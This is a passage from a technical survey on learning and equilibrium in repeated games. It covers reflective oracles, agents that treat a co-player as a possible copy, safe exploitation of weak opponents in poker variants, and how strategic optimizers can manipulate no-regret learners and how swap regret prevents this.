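- For every randomising strategy on the list, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising one would make with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response on the list.

In matching pennies, the argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the matcher's nearly best response is on the list. By the third requirement, so is a deterministic strategy that always makes a move the matcher might well have made. By the second, the list also contains an opponent that predicts each move of this deterministic strategy and shows the opposite. If the matcher plays the deterministic strategy against this opponent, it loses every round. But it also learns to predict the opponent, and could then win every round. The deterministic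 strategy therefore makes bad moves given what the matcher has learned. The original strategy makes the same moves with substantial probability, so it cannot be a nearly best response.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 from a different assumption. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. With probability one, rational players then fail to predict each other and don't converge to equilibrium. A rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to it. If the noise raises the matcher's payoff for matching on heads from 1 to 1.003, then at a forecast of 50% heads is worth 0.0015 and tails 0, so the matcher shows heads every time. For any given belief, an exact tie has probability zero. Without ties, both players are deterministic, and if either could predict the other, it would exploit the prediction.

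### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues got around these results by giving the players a common source of predictions. In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that returns answers no program could compute. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle* in 2015. It takes a program, an input and a number p, and returns yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p and no if the probability is below p. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random. The program it is given may query the same oracle.

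The random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle returns yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to return yes, a contradiction. A similar contradiction arises if r is above one half. The only consistent value is one half, and then the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Some programs never finish, and for those the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.

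The list of strategies now consists of everything that a program with random bits and access to the oracle can compute. Because programs can be numbered, a prior can give every strategy on the list positive probability. The list contains all ordinary computable strategies and also the best responses to such priors. An ordinary program can estimate the values of heads and tails ever more precisely, but it can't confirm that they are equal. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent with the oracle builds a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½ × (value of heads − value of tails), then queries the oracle on whether that probability exceeds ½. It shows heads if the oracle returns yes and tails otherwise. If the values are equal, the oracle answers at random, so the agent's choice is random too.

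Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this list because the list violates its third requirement. One strategy on it goes through a numbering of all programs and, in round t, does the opposite of what program t would do. Every deterministic strategy has a number, so this one differs from each of them in at least one round. The list avoids Foster and Young's result in a narrower sense, by excluding their payoff noise, so it doesn't show that learning survives that noise. It is countable, so it can't include payoffs with arbitrary real-valued noise, and the oracle's freedom over programs that never finish is enough to make the values in matching pennies tie exactly.

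Wyeth and colleagues also finished proving the link to Kalai and Lehrer's result, which the 2016 paper had left incomplete. In any computable repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over this list meet the grain-of-truth condition and approach equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up playing close to 50–50.

### Games the players don't know

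If the players must also learn the rules and payoffs of the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough. An agent may believe that any departure from its current policy would bring disaster. It then never departs, so it never sees evidence against the belief. In a repeated game with known payoffs, one could redefine how the co-players would react to a departure to fit such a belief, but here the mistake may be about the world's rewards.

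Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, which adds exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true for one stretch, and then picks again. Each stretch lasts until the rewards beyond it make up a small fraction of the discounted total. If each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before and the fraction is 10%, a stretch lasts 11 rounds. The fraction shrinks over time, so the stretches grow. If all players do this with a prior over everything computable with the oracle, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other agents exist.

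Optimality here means doing as well as possible from the current position, however bad it is. If an agent defects once against grim trigger while exploring, it loses cooperation forever, and constant defection then counts as optimal. Meulemans and colleagues point out that exploration can even incapacitate an agent without violating the guarantee, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

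### When the co-player may be a copy

The agents discussed so far hold beliefs about others and treat their own choices as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, whose beliefs are about whole universes that contain their own policy as well as everyone else's. Such an agent also updates its beliefs based on its own moves, so its choice to cooperate can be evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. It follows *evidential decision theory*, choosing the move with the best expected result when the move itself counts as evidence. An agent following *causal decision theory* would consider only what the move causes.

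In the main example, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes the other was drawn independently from a large list of deterministic strategies. Against a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against an independent player, cooperating always earns one point less than defecting. Each agent therefore cooperates once it believes the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

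The two agents really do follow the same rule, though neither knows this at first, so their moves always match. A copy was certain to match, while an independent strategy would have matched so far only with some probability m, which can fall as the rounds pass. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a copy are α to (1 − α)m, so the agents cooperate when α is greater than m/(1 + m). Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of independent strategies would keep defecting forever against a defector, and that half of the others still defecting would stop in each round. The prior then decides the outcome:

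| Prior probability of a copy | What both agents do |
|---|---|
| 60% | Cooperate from the first round |
| 30% | Defect twice, then cooperate forever |
| 15% | Defect four times, then cooperate forever |
| 9% | Defect forever |

A causal decision theorist would object that the co-player's move doesn't depend on the agent's, so defecting earns one point more whatever the co-player does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent's decision is an event in the world, and that ignoring what it reveals about similar agents makes forecasts worse. They also show that an ordinary Bayesian agent reaches the same threshold if it gives probability α to a world where the co-player copies its current move. This belief is causally false, since neither player reacts to the other's current move. Cooperation in the example thus comes from using one's own move to predict the co-player's simultaneous move,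 which either kind of agent can do.

They argue for a high α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, taking roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The agent can still be wrong to believe that its co-player is a copy. Against a co-player that always defects, the agent with a 30% prior sees two matching moves, cooperates in the third round and gets 0 instead of 1. That mismatch rules out a copy for good, so the agent loses only one point. If the stakes varied, though, an opponent could match every move until a high-stakes round and then defect.

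### What carries over to real agents

These guarantees concern the long run, and none of the convergence theorems limits how many rounds play can take to get close to equilibrium. The bound on surprise holds from the first round, but it depends on the probability the prior assigned to the co-player. A common choice of prior roughly halves a program's probability with each extra bit of its length. If the shortest description of the co-player takes a megabyte, the bound is about eight million bits, which is too large to be useful in a ten-round negotiation.

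No program can carry out these strategies exactly either. They are *limit-computable* for a suitable oracle, meaning a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right answer. Leike and colleagues explain that one can stop the program at any time and take its current answer, but one doesn't know whether that answer is close.

All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for humans, but suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues list it among the main limits of their theory, because the oracle's answers determine in advance how the players' predictions fit together. They see a practical counterpart in a neural network trained on records of agents predicting each other, which makes forecasts without simulating any agent. But they expect such a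 network to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

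## Profiting from a weak opponent without becoming exploitable

Forecasts of an opponent are rarely certain, so an agent that acts on one may gain or lose by it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent can work out how much it stands to gain or lose, because it can compare each outcome with the value of the game, which it can always guarantee itself.

Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time. A matcher who always shows heads wins an average of 0.2 points a round, compared with 0 for flipping a fair coin, but loses 1 point a round if the opponent switches to always showing tails. The matcher can instead show heads with probability 0.5 + d, which wins an average of 0.4d a round if the opponent stays at 60% heads and loses 2d against constant tails. Both amounts are proportional to d, so the matcher risks five points for every point it hopes to win, however small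 d is. If it thinks the opponent will either stay at 60% heads or switch to constant tails, favoring heads by any amount raises its average score only when the chance of staying is above 5/6.

No strategy avoids this trade-off. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures how far a strategy falls short of the best response to what the opponent actually does. In matching pennies, a matcher that expects the opponent to always show heads falls short by 1 if it tosses a coin, whether the belief is right or wrong. If it always shows heads, it falls short by 0 when the belief is right and by 2 when the opponent always shows tails. These two shortfalls add up to at least 2 for every strategy.

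Small errors in the forecast do little harm. If the opponent's true rate is 55%, always showing heads still earns 0.1 a round. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that in general using a slightly wrong model of the opponent earns only slightly less than using a perfect one. They also note that the model may be badly wrong if the sample is too small or the opponent has changed, either because it is learning too or because its early play was bait.

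### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The strictest response to this danger requires that the agent's expected total never fall below the value of the game times the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, recount that Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent under this rule, then disproved their own conjecture. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, let the agent risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

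An opponent makes a mistake called a *gift* when its strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. The agent earns more than the value of the game by playing that equilibrium strategy, and it can risk the surplus later.

Matching pennies has no gifts, because the agent's only equilibrium strategy is to play heads and tails with equal probability, which earns the same against every opponent strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has the same property. Ganzfried and Sun remark that leaning toward paper seems desirable after an opponent has played rock a thousand times, but doing so would not be strictly safe.

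The agent can't risk winnings that came from luck without becoming exploitable. Suppose a matcher tosses a coin in round 1, then always shows heads in round 2 if it won and tosses again if it lost. An opponent that knows this shows tails in round 2. The matcher averages 0 in round 1. In round 2 it loses 1 if it won the first round, which happens half the time, and otherwise averages 0, so its expected total is −0.5.

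Gifts exist in games where some moves lose even against equilibrium play. In Kuhn poker, each of two players puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of three, and either may bet one more chip. Calling a bet with the lowest card can never win, so a second player who does it loses an extra chip. Whether the first player gains from this mistake depends on which equilibrium strategy it uses. In one, it never opens with a bet, so the mistake never comes up. In others, it sometimes bets with its best and worst cards, and wins the extra chip when the second player calls with the lowest card. The agent can therefore choose the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against its forecast of the opponent, without taking any risk.

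As Jeary and Turrini restate it, Ganzfried and Sandholm's main algorithm, "risk what you've won in expectation", works as follows:

1. Open an account, k, with a balance of zero.
2. In each round, consider every strategy with exploitability of at most k, and play the one that earns most against the opponent model.
3. Observe the opponent's move and compute the strategy's average payoff against it, ignoring luck in the agent's own randomising. Where the opponent's strategy did not show, assume that it was playing its best reply.
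4. Subtract the value of the game from that payoff, add the result to k, update the opponent model and go back to step 2.

The balance never goes below zero, because a strategy with exploitability k earns at least the value of the game minus k. The agent's expected total is at least the value of the game times the number of rounds played, plus the balance, so its expected average per round never drops below the value.

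For example, suppose the opponent in matching pennies may also pass, which gives the matcher half a point whichever side it shows. One pass raises the matcher's balance to 0.5, so it may now show heads with probability 0.75, which has exploitability 0.5. If the opponent then shows heads, the balance rises to 1 and the matcher can safely show heads every time. If the opponent shows tails, the balance falls to 0 and the matcher has to toss a coin again. If the opponent never passes again and shows heads 60% of the time, the matcher has an 80% chance of eventually returning to the coin toss.

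The algorithm is this fragile because it stakes its whole balance on the forecast, which the safety guarantee permits but does not require. A matcher that stakes a fifth of its balance each round never runs out. Against the same opponent, it typically needs about 115 rounds to grow its balance from 0.5 to 5 points, where a fifth is enough to cover always showing heads. After that it earns the full 0.2 a round as long as the balance stays at 5 or more, so a single small gift can be enough to start exploiting an opponent who gives no others.

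### Accepting a small, fixed loss

A strictly safe agent wins nothing on average in matching pennies, however obvious the opponent's habit. An agent that risks a small fixed loss over the whole match can do better. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can cap its expected total loss at a constant, however long the match, and still win an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds against an opponent with a lasting weakness. The result requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every action, as the coin toss does. If the equilibrium leaves some out, the agent can still run the algorithm on the actions the equilibrium uses. The cap on losses holds against any opponent, but the winnings are guaranteed only against opponents whose play does not react to the agent's.

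The agent plays a blend of the equilibrium strategy and a learning algorithm's current choice, with very little weight on the learner at first. When the equilibrium strategy has clearly fallen behind the alternatives, the agent doubles the learner's weight and starts a new phase. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1 point compared with the equilibrium in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. A phase ends only once the agent has gained at least as much in it as it could have lost. The agent therefore enters the fourth phase at least 7 points ahead and can lose at most 8 in it, so it is never more than 1 point behind on average. Payoffs in matching pennies run from −1 to 1, twice that range, so the agent can fall at most 2 points behind on average.

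This protection makes the agent slower to exploit a weak opponent. For a 10,000-round match of matching pennies, the paper's formulas give the learner a starting weight of about 1 in 235. Against an opponent who plays heads 60% of the time, the agent would need roughly 4,700 rounds before it first doubled that weight, and the learner would get full weight only in matches of more than 250,000 rounds. However, the formulas are for an agent that sees only its own payoffs, and in matching pennies the agent can also see what the other side of its coin would have earned.

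### Restricted Nash responses

A looser guarantee limits the loss per round instead of over the whole match. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed in 2004 that an agent choose the most profitable strategy among those with exploitability of at most some number ε. This was hard to compute even in games of moderate size. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows how to find such strategies by solving a modified game. In this game the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p and can otherwise play anything, and the agent cannot see which case applies. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

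Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the agent's strategy. The agent's payoff in the modified game is p times what it earns against the model plus (1 − p) times what it earns against a free opponent that exploits it as much as possible. An equally or less exploitable strategy would earn at least as much against the free opponent. If it also earned more against the model, its total payoff would be higher, which is impossible because the agent's strategy already maximizes that total.

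In matching pennies with a model of 60% heads, the restricted Nash response is a fair coin when p is below 5/6, because the free opponent can play enough tails to bring the overall share of heads back to 50%. Above 5/6 the free opponent can't do this, and the response jumps to always heads. The threshold is the same as before because p corresponds to the agent's confidence in its forecast.

In poker the change is gradual, and a little risk buys a lot of profit. Johanson and colleagues tested this in two-player limit Texas hold'em, with results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. They modelled each of seven programs, typically from 5 million hands, and computed both a best response to each model and a restricted Nash response with exploitability near 100. The table shows the results of modelling A60, a very weak program:

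| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against all eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium program | +93 | +56 | 0 |

The eight programs include the near-equilibrium one, which ties with itself. The best response relies on A60's mistakes and loses to every other program. The restricted response wins only about a quarter as much against A60 as the best response does, but that is still six times as much as the near-equilibrium program wins, and it never loses badly.

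The researchers also built an agent that switched among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. It won by more than the near-equilibrium program did against two programs it had never modelled. The same agent did poorly against them when it used four best responses instead. Ganzfried and Sun consider restricted responses too cautious. They argue that an agent with a good model should guard against opponents close to that model, not against one that sometimes plays a perfect counter-strategy.

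### Checking a strategy before playing it

Few agents can study an opponent for 5 million hands first. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) propose CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), a method that builds a model of the opponent during play and checks the worst case of each new strategy before using it. They test it mainly on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and 288 distinct situations in which a player may have to act.

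The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. To gather evidence faster, it pools similar situations, such as all those in which the opponent holds a pair and faces a raise. In Leduc, it tracks 30 action frequencies across 12 pools and has a reference value for each frequency from equilibrium play.

Ordinary confidence intervals are unsuitable here because the agent checks these frequencies repeatedly. A 95% interval is reliable at one moment chosen in advance. An agent that recomputes it after every hand, and starts exploiting the first time the reference falls outside, will eventually do so by chance alone. A confidence sequence uses wider intervals that hold at every round simultaneously, so the agent can check at any time. With Li and Huang's settings, which share a 5% chance of error over all 30 frequencies, the interval after 100 observations extends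 about 23 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for an ordinary one. After 1,000 observations it extends about 7.

The agent treats a deviation as real only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the reference. It then models the opponent as playing the equilibrium strategy plus the smallest deviation the interval allows. Suppose the opponent should raise 10% of the time in some pool and has raised in 60 of 100 cases. The interval runs from about 37% to 83%, so the model adds 27 points to the opponent's raising frequency in those situations, not the observed 50. Everywhere else, the model assumes equilibrium play.

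Next, the agent computes a restricted response to this model. As in Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, it applies the probability p separately at each of the opponent's decisions, not once per hand. It then searches the entire game for the most damaging reply to the resulting strategy. The exploitability it finds is the strategy's *certificate*. If the certificate is within the budget, 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc, the agent may play the strategy and may try a higher p. Otherwise, it discards the strategy and lowers p. The agent runs this process at hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 of an 800-hand match.

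The certificate doesn't depend on the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's profit but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. This holds even against an opponent that knows the agent's current strategy and adapts to it. But the budget applies to each hand, so over 800 hands a budget of 0.15 chips permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips. Strict safety permits no expected loss, and the cap of Müller and colleagues would not grow with the length of the match.

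### What certified play earned

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc. Half of them made one or two glaring mistakes, such as folding the best hand, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The table shows each method's average gain per hand over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy it played, both in chips:

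| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Binary gate | 0.034 | not certified |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The binary gate tests a best response to its model on a tenth of hands and commits to it only once the winnings are statistically convincing. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much, but the gate is a weak baseline because it never reached a decision on some opponents and lost money to three of them by testing indefinitely. The fixed p of 0.5 gained almost as much as CS-RNR and stayed within the budget, though that method doesn't guarantee it. On a subset of the opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248. CS-RNR's main advantage is the guarantee, and it captured only 18% of the profit available to an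 agent that knew the opponent exactly.

The fixed mixture plays a best response to the model on half of the hands and an equilibrium strategy on the rest. It earned slightly more than CS-RNR but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. When the opponent model is close to equilibrium, a best response to it takes extreme actions for tiny gains, and a hostile opponent can punish those actions severely. Playing the best response half the time keeps half of that weakness, whereas a restricted response such as CS-RNR hedges at every decision.

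The researchers also ran CS-RNR against opponents designed to hurt it. One recomputed a perfect counter-strategy whenever the agent changed its play. In the agent's worst hand against this opponent, it lost 0.063 chips on average, exactly the certified amount, while the same system without a budget lost 1.79 a hand. Another opponent posed as a weak player and then switched to punishing the agent's response. It won 0.009 chips a hand from the agent and 1.25 from the system without a budget. Across Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, losses in all 36,000 audited hands stayed within their certificates. Because the bound is proven, the audit mainly tests the software, not the theory.

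### Slow evidence and hidden cards

The agent is protected from the first hand, but it can profit from a weakness only after gathering evidence of it. In 800 hands of Leduc, each pool gets between 40 and 155 observations, too few to confirm a small deviation. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time and equilibrium play would take it 10% of the time, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the deviation. For longer matches, Li and Huang used a narrower margin and a different type of interval. With these changes, the number of opponents with small deviations that CS-RNR exploited rose from 1 of 12 after 800 hands to 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

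In the larger version of Leduc, which has five ranks instead of three and 780 situations, the corresponding numbers were 0, 1 and 4. Even after 5,000 hands the average gain was 0.007 chips a hand, while a best response to each opponent's true strategy would have earned 0.38. Three opponents blundered when holding a pair, and a player who knew this could have gained 1.30 to 1.39 chips a hand. CS-RNR earned nothing from these blunders in 800 hands, because the situation came up too rarely to confirm them.

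Playing longer doesn't always fix the problem, because when a poker player folds, the other never sees the cards. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, shows that a player who estimates only from revealed hands will settle on the wrong answer and become more confident in it as the data grow. Suppose the opponent holds a high or a low card with equal probability and either calls a bet, revealing the card, or folds. All the revealed hands are calls, so the estimated folding rate for each card is zero, whatever the true rate.

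If the agent plays so that every hand the opponent doesn't fold reaches a showdown, it can use the odds of the deal to work out how often the opponent really folds each card. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a high or a low card, and 100 bets lead to 40 showdowns with the high card and 20 with the low card. The opponent then folded about 10 of its 50 high cards and 30 of its 50 low ones. Playing this way is a probe, and like the probes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can lower the agent's payoff. Guo restricts the agent to probes whose worst-case payoff stays above a chosen floor, and calculates how often a safe probe can reach each decision. The less often it can, the more hands the agent needs. Against an opponent that folds too often in the last betting round, safe probing over a million hands raised the gain the agent could certify from 0.485 to 0.692.

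### When the game is too large to solve

To certify that a strategy's exploitability is at most some amount, the agent must find the most damaging reply and rule out that any other reply does more damage. A partial search might find a reply that beats the strategy by 0.1 and miss one that beats it by 2, so it shows only that exploitability is at least 0.1. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) notes that finding the most damaging reply conventionally requires a pass through the full game tree. In Leduc this takes 3 milliseconds, compared with the 7 seconds Li and Huang's agent needs to compute the strategy itself. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so a computer checking a billion states a second would need 29 years for one pass. Researchers have found faster methods for that game, but two-player no-limit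 hold'em is far larger, with around 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

In such games an agent can compute restricted responses only a few moves at a time. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) stops the search at a set depth and uses an estimated value for each position beyond it. The agent can still trade profit for safety by adjusting p, but the theoretical guarantee weakens as the errors in the estimates grow.

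Strict safety is also harder to achieve in large games, because the agent needs an exact equilibrium strategy to play while its account is empty. In practice, designers solve a simplified game and translate the answer back, which gives only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game in the algorithm with a lower number, the worst-case payoff of the agent's approximate strategy. The resulting guarantee, which they call *prime-safe*, is that exploitation never makes the agent's worst case worse than if it had kept playing its original strategy. The agent still has to compute that worst case, so it needs either a game small enough to search or a reliable bound.

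They tested this in Kuhn poker with six cards, using starting strategies from versions with fewer cards. The strategy from the three-card version guaranteed −0.098 chips a hand, while a near-exact solution guaranteed −0.061. Over 1,000 hands against an opponent that played at random, the three-card strategy earned 0.036 a hand alone and 0.481 with prime-safe exploitation. Against a harder opponent, which played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response, exploitation cut the loss from 0.085 to 0.047 a hand. A version that saved its account for the end of the match did slightly worse against this opponent than not exploiting.

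Against the random player, the weak strategy with exploitation even beat the near-exact one with exploitation, which earned 0.270, probably because a lower floor makes more of the opponent's play count as a gift. In matching pennies, for example, a matcher whose original strategy shows heads 55% of the time guarantees an expected payoff of at least −0.1 a round. Each time the opponent shows heads, the matcher earns 0.1 on average, which is 0.2 above its floor. After five heads, or about eight rounds against the 60% opponent, its account is large enough for it to switch to always showing heads. A matcher that starts with the fair coin can never make that switch under strict safety, but it also never risks an expected loss.

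## Learning algorithms that a strategic opponent cannot steer

The agents in the last section forecast their opponent's play and limited how much they risked on the forecast. An agent can instead keep a record of what each of its actions would have earned so far and play the ones with better records more often. Such learning algorithms have proven guarantees that hold whatever the other players do, in both zero-sum and general-sum games. But an opponent that knows the algorithm can plan around it, and the most common guarantee does not prevent this.

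### External regret

An agent's *external regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves it observed. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads in 7 of 10 rounds and the matcher finishes with 2 points. Always showing heads would have earned 4, so the matcher's external regret is 2 points, or 0.2 a round. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the match gets longer, against any opponent.

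Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* why a no-regret algorithm has to randomise. An opponent could predict a deterministic algorithm's next action in each round, then give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The algorithm would get 0 in every round, while always playing any action it chose in at most half of the rounds would have averaged at least 1/2 per round.

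The standard solution is *exponential weights*. In each round it chooses an action with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is the total that the action would have earned so far, h is the highest possible payoff in a round and ε is a learning rate. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles each time it would have paid 1. A high rate adapts quickly, but an opponent can whipsaw it by changing which action pays. A low rate is steadier but slower to find a good action. For k actions and n rounds, the rate √(ln k / n) balances these dangers and keeps the average regret to at most

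2h · √(ln k / n).

With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the rate is about 0.008 and the bound is about 0.017 a round. If the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, it must sometimes try the other actions to learn their payoffs. The usual algorithm for that case is Exp3, and the bound Hartline quotes for it comes to about 0.031 a round.

In a zero-sum game, low external regret protects an agent. In matching pennies, at least one of the two fixed actions breaks even or better against any record of play, so the average payoff of an agent with low regret can't fall far below 0. Payoffs there span 2 points, which doubles the bound to 0.033 a round, or 333 points over 10,000 rounds. This cap is much looser than the 2 points that Müller and colleagues guarantee, but the agent doesn't need an equilibrium strategy to get it.

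### What an opponent gains by committing

General-sum games need a different benchmark, the *Stackelberg value*, which is the highest payoff a player can get by committing to a strategy first and facing a best response to it. In Chicken, if one driver credibly commits to driving on, the other's best response is to swerve, so the Stackelberg value is 1. The player may also commit to a mixed strategy, and if the co-player has several best responses, the usual definition assumes that it picks the one the committed player prefers. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium, because the player could commit to its part of that equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the value of the game.

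Against a no-regret learner, an opponent can get this payoff without announcing anything. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), the opponent repeats its Stackelberg mix in every round, tilted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Every other action then earns the learner less by at least a fixed amount. A learner with vanishing regret can choose such actions in only a vanishing share of rounds, so the opponent can bring its average payoff as close to the Stackelberg value as it likes. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

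Any agent that learns to best-respond has this disadvantage, as the friend who learned to go to Stravinsky did, so it doesn't count as manipulation by itself. A learning algorithm is *non-manipulable* if, in the long run, an optimizer can't earn more by varying its play than by repeating one fixed mixed action.

### Teaching a habit, then exploiting it

Deng and colleagues show that an optimizer can manipulate many no-regret algorithms. In the game below, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column, with the optimizer's payoff listed first. The 0.1 stands in for a payoff that, in their paper, shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer.

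| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid. If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Mid and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

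Now suppose the match lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always chooses the column that would have earned it the most so far, as in fictitious play. The optimizer plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| After round | Left's record | Mid's record | Right's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 |

During the first half the learner chooses Left, and the optimizer gets 0. Left's lead disappears within 500 rounds of the switch to Bottom. The learner should then move to Mid, but Mid fell thousands of points behind Right in the first half and catches up only in the last round. The learner therefore chooses Right for about 4,500 rounds, earning the optimizer 2 points each time. The optimizer averages 0.9 a round, and this approaches 1 in longer matches as the 0.1 shrinks.

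The learner has no external regret. It won 500 points with Left, lost them, and then got 0 a round, for a total of 0. Playing Mid or Right in every round would also have earned 0, and playing Left in every round would have lost 4,500.

The same plan works against every *mean-based* algorithm, meaning one that almost never chooses an action whose record is clearly behind the best. Exponential weights and the common versions of Exp3 are mean-based. Exponential weights is slower to settle on Left, because Left's small lead barely changes the probabilities at first. Over 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate set as above, the plan earns the optimizer about 0.6 a round, and the learner's average regret stays within its bound.

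### Swap regret

The learner switched from Left to Right after the optimizer changed rows, but Mid would have been a better response. *Swap regret* measures this kind of failure. It is how much more the agent would have earned if, for each action, it had replaced every use of that action with the single action that would have earned the most in those rounds. In the example, the optimizer played Bottom in every round where the learner played Right, so playing Mid instead would have gained 1 point in each. The learner's swap regret is therefore about 4,500 points, or 0.45 a round.

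Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't earn more than its Stackelberg value, in the long run, against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In each group, that action must be nearly a best response to the optimizer's average mix of actions, or swapping it for a better one would have gained the learner a lot. The optimizer therefore earns about what it would have earned by committing to that mix against a best response, which is at most its Stackelberg value. In the example, a learner without swap regret would keep choosing Right only if the optimizer had played Bottom in at most half of the rounds where the learner chose Right, and the optimizer would then average 0 or less in those rounds.

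Low external regret is enough to prevent steering in two cases. The first is a zero-sum game, where the payoff the learner secures limits what the optimizer can get. The second is a game where the learner has only two actions. Replacing one action with the other everywhere is the same as always playing the other, so low external regret means the learner would gain little from it. The gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from the two one-way replacements, so it is also small. This is why the plan in the game above needs the third column.

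Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. In Hartline's explanation, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its actions. In each round, every copy recommends a mix of actions. The agent then chooses its own mix so that picking a copy with those probabilities and following its recommendation would give each action the same probability as the mix itself. Suppose the copy for heads recommends heads 90% of the time and the copy for tails recommends heads 30% of the time. The agent then plays heads 75% of the time, since 0.9 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 75%. Each copy learns from the payoffs in proportion to how often the agent plays its action. Its low external regret therefore means that the agent couldn't have gained much by switching to any one other action whenever it played that copy's action.

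This protection adds little to the bound on regret per round. For k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, Hartline bounds average swap regret by 2h · √(k ln k / n). With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.036 per round, compared with 0.021 for the external regret of plain exponential weights.

An agent must have low swap regret to be safe from manipulation in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if some sequence of payoffs gives an algorithm a total swap regret of R, then there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more against it than the optimizer's total Stackelberg value over the same rounds. The game they construct may need 2^N actions for the optimizer if the learner has N actions.

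### What an algorithm puts on the menu

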